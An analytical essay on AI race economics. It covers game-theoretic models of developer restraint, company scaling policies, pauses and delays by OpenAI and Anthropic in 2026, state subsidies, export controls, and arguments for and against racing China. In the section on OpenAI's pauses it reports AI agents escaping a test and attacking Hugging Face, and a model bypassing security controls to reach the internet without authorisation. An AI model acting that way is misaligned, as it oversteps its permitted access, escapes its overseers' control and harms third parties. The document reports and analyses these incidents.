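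Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one developer credibly commits to restraint, but in Gan's model the response to a small cut depends on the number of developers and on how large the prize is compared with the business each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than 3 times that business, and with four, only if it is worth more than 8 times. Below those thresholds, they speed up because a weaker competitor makes the prize easier to win. Gan's baseline is exactly at the threshold for three developers, so a small cut by one would have no effect on the others.

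A developer might accept the cost of restraint if it cared about more than profit. Gans (2025) concludes in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* that this would not be enough, even assuming that safe AGI products are possible and that some funders will pay for them at the expense of profit. Ordinary companies can still build unrestricted products, which the socially minded developer does not want people to use.

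The safe developer must win over every customer who prefers the unrestricted product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers value the unrestricted product at 10 and the safe one at 7, and that each costs 2 to supply. A company selling the unrestricted product can cut its price to 2, which leaves the customer 8 better off. To match that, the safe developer would have to pay each customer 1 to take its product. Even a rich foundation could not fund this for long across a whole economy.

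Gans concludes that limiting the use of unrestricted products would be prohibitively expensive, so the socially minded developer does not try to forestall them by building AGI first. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, went further, concluding that such a developer would have "neither the incentive nor ability" to limit the use of these products. The published claim is easier to defend, since a donor with enough money could presumably pay customers not to use them.

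Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a cautious newcomer, finding that a publicly supported project that puts safety before speed could improve the outcome and make private competitors more careful. The two papers consider different dangers. A cautious project can help if the danger is who builds AGI first and how hastily, but much less if it is the products that anyone can sell afterwards.

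### What would happen if developers published everything

Gan concludes that open research would slow AI down in an ideal case where every developer publishes all its findings on capabilities immediately. All three developers then work from the same frontier, and their research falls to the level of the common rule, although nobody has imposed it. People often expect open research to speed AI up, because everyone can build on everyone else's work.

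Publication removes the contest because no developer can get ahead. It also removes the hazard externality. When research is secret, a developer that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add by speeding up together. When research is public, its extra effort advances everyone a third as far as if all three had made that effort. It then gets a third of the benefit and adds a third of the hazard, so it weighs them in the same proportion as a single owner would.

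Actual releases are very different. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month lead, and research it never publishes gives it a further advantage. Offering a finished model for download doesn't reveal everything its developer learned while training it. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out. Late or partial publication could even speed up the race if it brought more followers close to the leader without removing the leader's advantage.

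This calculation ignores another drawback of immediate publication. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI. If the findings also helped strangers build weapons or break into computer systems, publishing them could increase the danger of misuse while reducing the danger of losing control. Developers could instead reveal how much computing power they spend on safety, which would give away no discoveries, but the contest between them would continue.

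### The cost of having fewer developers

If more developers make the race more dangerous, governments might want fewer of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some circumstances. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

Supporters of consolidation in AI hope that fewer competitors will mean slower progress, which merger authorities usually treat as a harm. American authorities challenged 109 mergers between 2000 and 2003, and in 41 of those cases they cited the effect on innovation. But it isn't certain that consolidation would slow research, because Gilbert finds that economic theory offers no single prediction about competition and innovation that holds in all markets. For new products, there is little evidence that monopoly promotes innovation, and some evidence suggests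 that innovation thrives under competition. This modestly supports the claim that fewer AI developers would move more slowly, though none of the evidence concerns firms that share a risk of catastrophe.

Slowing AI development by reducing competition would leave customers with higher prices and fewer services. In a textbook market where demand is 100 minus the price and each unit costs 20 to supply, three equal firms that each choose how much to sell would charge 40 and sell 60 units between them. A monopolist would charge 60 and sell 40. For AI, the lost sales might include tutoring, medical advice and research that people could otherwise have afforded.

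Higher prices have some benefit if AI displaces workers. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find that a firm that values stability should at first charge more than the price that maximises its profit, especially if its AI may replace people on low incomes. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.) A monopolist, however, would raise its price to increase its profit and would have no particular reason to spare the lowest-paid.

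Many people worry more about concentrated power than about prices. A sole developer of AI that surpassed every human scientist would decide who could use it and on what terms, and a government that depended on the developer would struggle to regulate it. Customers could not switch to a competitor if the developer became careless. The developer would still ignore the public's losses in a catastrophe.

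Partial consolidation does not look worthwhile even on Gan's most alarming assumptions. Going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, so catastrophe remains more likely than not. A monopoly lowers it to 6 percent, but so would a common rule on research among three independent companies. They could go on competing for customers and would have more computing power free to serve them. Someone would have to enforce the rule, though, because each company would gain by breaking it.

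## What have AI companies done when restraint was costly?

No common rule yet limits the speed of AI research, so any developer that has slowed down has done so by choice. If developers cared only about profit, their delays should be short or prevent faults that customers would notice. A profit motive would not easily explain why a company gave up a great deal of money, or a valuable lead, mainly to protect strangers.

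Companies withheld models long before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for nine months for fear that people would misuse it. The wait cost OpenAI little, as it had nothing to sell yet. Google built capable chatbots in 2020 and 2021 but didn't release one until 2023, when it launched Bard a few months after OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular. Google worried about its reputation, but a chatbot might also have taken users from its search engine, so caution and the replacement effect could each explain the delay. Anthropic says it had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won most of the consumer market, and Claude followed in March 2023. Anthropic's decision is the hardest of the three to explain by profit, though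 nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how valuable a chatbot would be.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023 the leading developers have published policies on the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its precautions. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise with a weaker one. Under the new promise, if Anthropic leads the field and sees a serious danger, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer has a lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change by saying that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

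In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 policy that its adoption of the policy's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 policy had a similar effect, because Meta counted a model as dangerous only if it enabled an attack that nothing else made possible. Once a rival sold a model that could help with the attack, Meta's would no longer count as dangerous.

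A promise of this kind allows the longest delay when the company is far ahead. With a two-month lead, Anthropic could delay for two months. If OpenAI caught up, the promised delay would fall to zero, and the two companies would then have the most reason to race.

The exceptions make sense if the danger comes from whoever first builds a given model, but less sense if each developer adds its own danger, as in Gan's model. They also contain only half of the strategy that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company warns its rivals that it may relax its precautions if they do, but it doesn't promise to slow down once they have.

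Companies can also rewrite these policies whenever they like. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that in August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that an unreleased model might have reached OpenAI's highest category of cybersecurity risk, while it was also rewriting the framework that defines that category. OpenAI decides what the new rules will be, and they may be stricter, since it wanted the framework to keep up with more capable systems.

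### Lost customers and a withheld model

The best evidence of costly restraint in 2026 concerns limits on how AI is used rather than on research. In February Anthropic lost the US government's business because it refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits. The dispute brought Anthropic publicity and new users, which may have made up for some of the loss. But the company could hardly have counted on that when it refused, so its refusal looks more like conviction than a search for profit, though it did nothing to slow the development of AI.

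In April Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos, from general sale. The company revealed on 7 April that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. In June it released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public, according to The Decoder.

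The public therefore waited about two months, and Anthropic lost whatever it would have earned from other customers in that time. It had commercial reasons to accept this. If criminals had used Mythos to break into banks, the banks might have sued Anthropic or stopped buying from it. Withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell also advertises the next one, and a company with too few chips to serve everybody has to ration access anyway. Someone who cared only about the public would have made the same decision, so we can't infer much about Anthropic's motives from it. The delay didn't stop Anthropic from using Mythos in its own research.

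Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The company disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. It wanted a mechanism that could verify whether rivals had paused. The oracore.dev opinion piece *Anthropic is right* defends the demand for verification, arguing that a company slowing alone would bear the cost while the risk remained.

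Anthropic didn't pause, and that same month it released Fable 5 and filed draft papers for its stock-market listing. A company can consistently want everyone to stop while refusing to stop alone. Even a company interested only in profit could sincerely take that position, so the June statement is poor evidence of concern for safety.

### The employees' petition

In July, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition urging the US government to support an international framework capable of slowing AI development. It had more than 1,200 signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies by the time Axios wrote about it. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments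 to tolerate catastrophic risks.

Many of these people presumably own shares in their employers, and a slowdown could make those shares less valuable, so concern about safety explains the petition better than self-interest does. But signing it required little sacrifice. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and employees rarely risk much by agreeing with their chief executive. The signatories asked governments to act, but didn't threaten to stop work if nobody did.

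A few employees did make sacrifices. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", according to Axios. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

### OpenAI stops and starts again

OpenAI was the first large developer to interrupt its research in 2026. In July its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In early August OpenAI paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, and delayed its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

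OpenAI stopped Astra's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks. It also put further training plans on hold. The company explained why on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Dupré reports.

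OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later. That weekend its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in the same month, after one of them bypassed security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

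Customers seldom reward pauses in research like these. But OpenAI had a strong self-interested reason for them, because its agents had broken into other companies' computers and it would be responsible for any further attacks. A company that cared only about money would probably have paused to fix its security. It might not have paused later training too, so concern about safety seems a better explanation than profit for that part of the decision.

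The cost of the pauses is hard to estimate because they freed chips that OpenAI needed for its customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. This freeze had nothing to do with safety, but it would have been easy to mistake for restraint if OpenAI had described it that way.

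### Amodei's September essay and its critics

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the following day and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also said the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over computers across the whole internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

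Amodei's essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a wider agreement. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators, a degree of openness its rivals had not yet matched, but put off limits on speed until other companies and governments would join in. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and thought a coordinated slowdown could provide the time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

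The replies were friendly. Siddiqui reports that Altman had already told OpenAI's staff he was considering a voluntary pause with rivals. Altman now said that a greater focus on safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he also supported independent auditors and shared standards, and insisted that pacing doesn't mean stopping. Hassabis had already given the idea conditional support in January.

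Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, also responded favourably. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No leading developer paused, and Musk founded xAI that year. Amodei wrote in September that the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. That is a fair point about the letter, but it doesn't explain why Musk would sign it and also start another AI company.

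Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Amodei, he writes, was "not worried enough to delay going public" when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

The first part of this criticism is strong. A limit that binds every company tends to preserve their relative positions, so the leader has a selfish reason to want one. The point about the listing is harder to assess. The proceeds can pay for a lot of research, so postponing the sale might have slowed Anthropic down. But a postponed listing isn't reliable evidence of concern about safety either. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026 and cited AI safety. OpenAI's heavy losses would have made it a bad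 time to sell shares anyway.

Companies can also support restraint in public while opposing it elsewhere. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require.

### What Anthropic gave up in November

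On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay to its own research for the first time. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

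The company also moved dozens of engineers and researchers from the teams that build and run its models to indefinite work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). At $400,000 a year, roughly what Karpf has seen Anthropic offer for entry-level jobs, 100 people would cost $40 million, less than a thousandth of its annualised revenue. The larger loss is the research they would otherwise have done, because good AI researchers are scarce and these moves could last much longer than six weeks.

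The cost of the delay itself depends on what rivals do in the meantime. If the new model would add $1 billion a month to profit, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of its third-quarter revenue. It could recover part of this by using the idle chips to serve customers. If a rival took the lead during those weeks and customers moved to it, Anthropic could lose much more. Amodei's argument that the delay is very substantial depends on this risk, since six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

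Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that they had dipped below their offer price of $83 a week earlier. Perhaps investors thought a six-week delay was worth it to protect the company's secrets and reputation. They may equally have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Nolan writes that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought them overblown. The rise still counts against the claim that shareholders will always punish a developer for slowing down.

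Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, and to improve alignment. Both would also be good for business. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying for the research, so Anthropic would want to guard them even if it didn't care about safety. Better alignment should also please customers, who had made several complaints about Anthropic's recent models. The 14-day wait, described below, brings fewer such benefits.

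Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to the next stage of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. A third thought the whole package was costly, and defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally with the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium. By that reasoning, a company that sincerely fears catastrophe might usually behave like one that wants to win.

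Outside evaluators could eventually find out whether Anthropic had planned to begin training in November. Amodei writes that they have begun working inside the company.

### Three days from a six-week delay

A delay that is expensive for a company can still do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the pretraining delay will postpone them by a median of only two to three days. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

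The estimate is so low largely because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving existing models and testing new methods, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November. Other developers also continue their work. Anthropic had also been speeding up before it slowed down. ABC News reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all research at Anthropic had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at the new speed would produce as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old speed.

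Anthropic's other experiment may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how long such waits would delay AI that can do all AI research, and AI that can do nearly all office work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

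| Wait after each new model | All AI research | Nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The first two columns are Lifland's estimates and the last is Gould and Bostock's. All of them assume that the wait recurs with every new model throughout the takeoff period, so a 14-day wait can cause more than 14 days of delay. Gould and Bostock explain that the extra delay is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation because they used the AI Futures Project's own model of the takeoff. If the figures are roughly right, even the longer wait would provide only a fraction of the year or two that Amodei wanted.

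Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the shorter one. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. If AI needed six more generations after self-improvement took off, which he calls an optimistic assumption, the waits would add up to 84 days.

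Häggström is judging whether the step is enough to make AI safe, and it plainly isn't. But it deserves more credit as evidence about Anthropic's motives. Keeping its best model out of research for two weeks slows the part of the business that Anthropic considers most important, with no obvious benefit to customers. The sacrifice is small, but profit doesn't easily explain it, except as a way to win the trust of regulators, staff and the public.

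Anthropic had reason to want that trust. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan adds that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company.

Amodei defends Anthropic more broadly by arguing that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that this changes what rivals do. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. If he is right, competing for staff gives companies a reason to adopt safety practices that competing for customers may not.

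Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that the company encourages others both to race towards superintelligence and to be careful. The record of 2026 supports his view of the claim about sacrifices, which is that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and in other cases had less choice than outsiders could see.

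### Whether rivals followed

OpenAI responded within hours with its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, implies that Altman himself could do something about the pace.

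This is a little unfair, since OpenAI had delayed training twice since July and had done so before Anthropic. But the two companies' delays did not coincide, and neither company delayed in response to the other. OpenAI released Astra while Amodei was preparing to ask for a slowdown, and had already resumed selling its newest models when Anthropic stopped releasing its own. Nothing the two leading developers have done so far resembles the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three proposals for pacing that the industry has discussed, and stresses how hard it will be to get every leading developer to agree on one.

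Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced any comparable delay in training. Meta had a similar reason to stop, because it discovered a security breach by its own AI after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Some of these companies may have slowed down secretly, which would still reduce the danger a little but could not reassure a rival that was waiting for others to slow first.

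January will be a better test of Anthropic's restraint. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic still isn't satisfied with its own precautions, delaying another six weeks would cost it far more than the first six.

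## Do states weaken or strengthen firms' restraint?

If AI caused a catastrophe, a state would lose far more than the company responsible. Suppose again that a disaster destroyed ten years of the world's output, or about $1,000 trillion. The United States produces about a quarter of that output, so it would lose about $250 trillion, more than 140 times the most that Anthropic's shareholders could lose. At a 1 percent risk, the expected loss is $2.5 trillion for the country and $17.5 billion for the shareholders. A government that acted for the whole country would therefore accept much less risk than a developer. But it would ignore the three quarters of the damage that fell on other countries, so the hazard externality also exists between states. Politicians who face an election in two years may also ignore much of the damage to their own country.

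A state also loses revenue when AI replaces workers. Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earns $60,000 with AI that costs $18,000. At roughly the American tax rates given earlier, the government loses $15,300 in tax on the wage and collects $900 in tax on the AI spending. If the firm keeps the $42,000 it saves as profit, a 21 percent corporate tax brings in $8,820, which leaves the government about $5,600 short before it pays any unemployment benefit. If competition forces the firm to pass the $42,000 on to customers, the shortfall is $14,400.

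A government could replace lost wage taxes by taxing AI developers more heavily, if it has the power to tax them. A country whose employers buy AI from abroad loses the tax on wages and gains little in return. Even the loss of revenue can therefore make a state want its own developers to outcompete foreign ones.

States have a much stronger reason than firms to hurry. A firm that loses the race loses customers, but a state may fear that the winner will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate every other country. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take fewer precautions when they feel more enmity towards their rivals.

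### How rivalry between states reaches companies

States can make AI development cheaper. In 2022 the US Congress set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories, and in 2024 China put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third round of its chip fund. In the earlier example of a developer with costs of 8*x*² and revenue of 10*x*, the most profitable stopping point was a capability of 0.625. If a state paid a quarter of the costs, that point would rise to 0.83, and if it paid three eighths, the developer would continue to the frontier. A subsidy can therefore remove a commercial reason to stop, even if nobody in government intended that.

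Export controls target the rival's developers instead. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has seen few Chinese orders for it. He thinks China is trying to build its own chips and is "probably many years behind". According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington feared, by contrast, that China was gaining the upper hand in AI. They thought further American controls would only push Chinese firms towards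 self-sufficiency.

Controls that widen the American lead give American developers more time to slow down safely. Developers may not use that time to slow down, because the controls are usually meant to keep the lead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about resources also applies, since a Chinese developer with fewer chips has fewer to use for safety.

Companies also use the rivalry to argue against regulation. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's argument that rules on the use of copyrighted material would damage America's prospects against China. A developer benefits when officials believe this, whether or not it is true.

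### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that buys AI can also penalise a developer for limiting how the AI is used. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows one such dispute through the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later.

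On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The penalty affects more than the Pentagon's contracts. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company that makes aircraft parts, for example, might stop using Claude in its accounts department as a precaution. Anthropic can therefore lose customers who don't object to its limits.

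Two courts have disagreed about the government's action. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

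The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands.

The case is strong evidence that a state can make it expensive for a firm to restrict how its AI is used. It is weaker evidence about the pace of research, because Anthropic could have paused training for a year without breaking any term the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI also said that its Pentagon agreement contained similar limits, so the limits alone may not explain the penalty. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, but a developer with less money and more government business would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

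### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Bessent argues that America can't pause because China won't. That argument depends on how far ahead America is. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That estimate is nearly a year old, but Willison's description of DeepSeek V4 as almost on the frontier suggests that China was still close behind in the spring.

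Suppose every American developer stopped completely while Chinese developers continued at full speed.

| Length of the American stop | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2.5 months ahead | 5.5 months ahead | 12.5 months ahead |
| Three months | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead | 11 months ahead |
| One year | 8 months behind | 5 months behind | 2 months ahead |

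In every column, American developers could stop together for three months and still lead. If they ran at half speed for a year, they would lose six months, roughly their average lead. Competition from China is therefore a poor objection to a short joint delay, but a good one to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless China slows down too. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic can't stop alone, since OpenAI would overtake it long before any Chinese company did.

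The table is probably too pessimistic about long delays. Followers can learn from the leader's products and published methods, and they would have less to learn if the leader stopped. If Bessent is right that Chinese chips are many years behind, China would also find it hard to keep up its pace without a leader to follow. His view of the chips is hard to reconcile with his view that America has no time to spare.

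But a Chinese model can do harm without leading the field. Bessent calls American labs' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use to break into computers. This threat is a clearer reason for American companies to keep improving their defences, which they could do during a pause in training larger models, than to build the next model as fast as possible.

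### The case for racing

Before attacking the view that a state should race, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it from four assumptions.

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever alone controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who that is.
4. Some other state is racing, or probably will.

The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays have reportedly influenced officials in Washington, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

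Many supporters of racing accept that AI is dangerous but argue that slowing it down would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and to help with the work. They also expect AI to speed up its own development, so a lead of a few months could become decisive before a rival could respond. They add that if AI can cure diseases, more people will die of those diseases each year it is delayed.

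The case for racing is most persuasive against a rival that will race whatever anyone else does. Restraint then does little to reduce the danger, and it lets the rival decide what happens afterwards. A state that thinks it is the more careful of the two has another reason to go first, as in Tan's saviour premium. It might also hope to build a long lead and use it for safety work at the most dangerous stage, which it couldn't do if it were level with its rival.

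Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that any state can be certain its rival will race, and they don't say what a state with that certainty should do. Writing in 2025, they didn't think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between countries and many leading models were open to anyone. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good public evidence that China was pursuing such a race. If China wasn't racing, an American decision to race could prompt it to start.

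### Where the case for racing may fail

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue first that supporters of racing consider too few dangers. Even an AI that does exactly what its owners want could help them seize power. A state that feared a rival was about to build such an AI could attack first. AI might also locate nuclear submarines and missile launchers well enough to make a surprise attack tempting, and a race would leave diplomats less time to prevent such an attack. Safety research on the models themselves solves none of these problems.

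Racing also makes that research less useful. If it doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. And a test that finds a model dangerous helps only if someone can stop the model's development, which a state determined to win has trouble doing.

The prize for leading in AI may also be smaller than it looks. A country might need to be many generations ahead, rather than one, to dominate its rivals. Long leads are hard to keep because spies can steal a model. AI companies are generally thought to reach the second or third level on a five-level scale of security, and only the fifth level withstands the best-equipped states. A state that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

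The two philosophers express each step of their argument as a change in what the states stand to gain. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for a state, though only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The view that states should race** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Racing is more dangerous** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
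| **Winning may not bring dominance** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cooperation brings further benefits** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. A state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 or 1 rather than 0). The last row is an assurance game, because a state whose rival holds back prefers to hold back too (5 rather than 3).

The third row helps the argument less than it seems to. The philosophers correctly say that racing is no longer strictly dominant, since a state whose rival holds back gets 3 either way. But a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back still does better by racing, because restraint gains it nothing if the rival holds back and loses it 1 if the rival races. So with these numbers, a cautious state's reason to hold back has to come from the benefits of cooperation, not from the dangers of racing or doubts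 about the prize.

The argument therefore depends most on its last step, where mutual restraint becomes worth 5 rather than 3 because states could share safety research, agree on tests and become less likely to fight each other. Someone who thinks an agreement between states can't be enforced will not accept that increase. The Cold War showed that enemies can cooperate in this way, and inspectors could probably find the huge data centres that train the most advanced models. But more efficient training methods may eventually make such data centres unnecessary, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for punishing a state that cheats.

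### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states might restrain developers without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt, through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*. The threat would give a developer a self-interested reason to stop, since a rival state might destroy its data centre if it began another training run.

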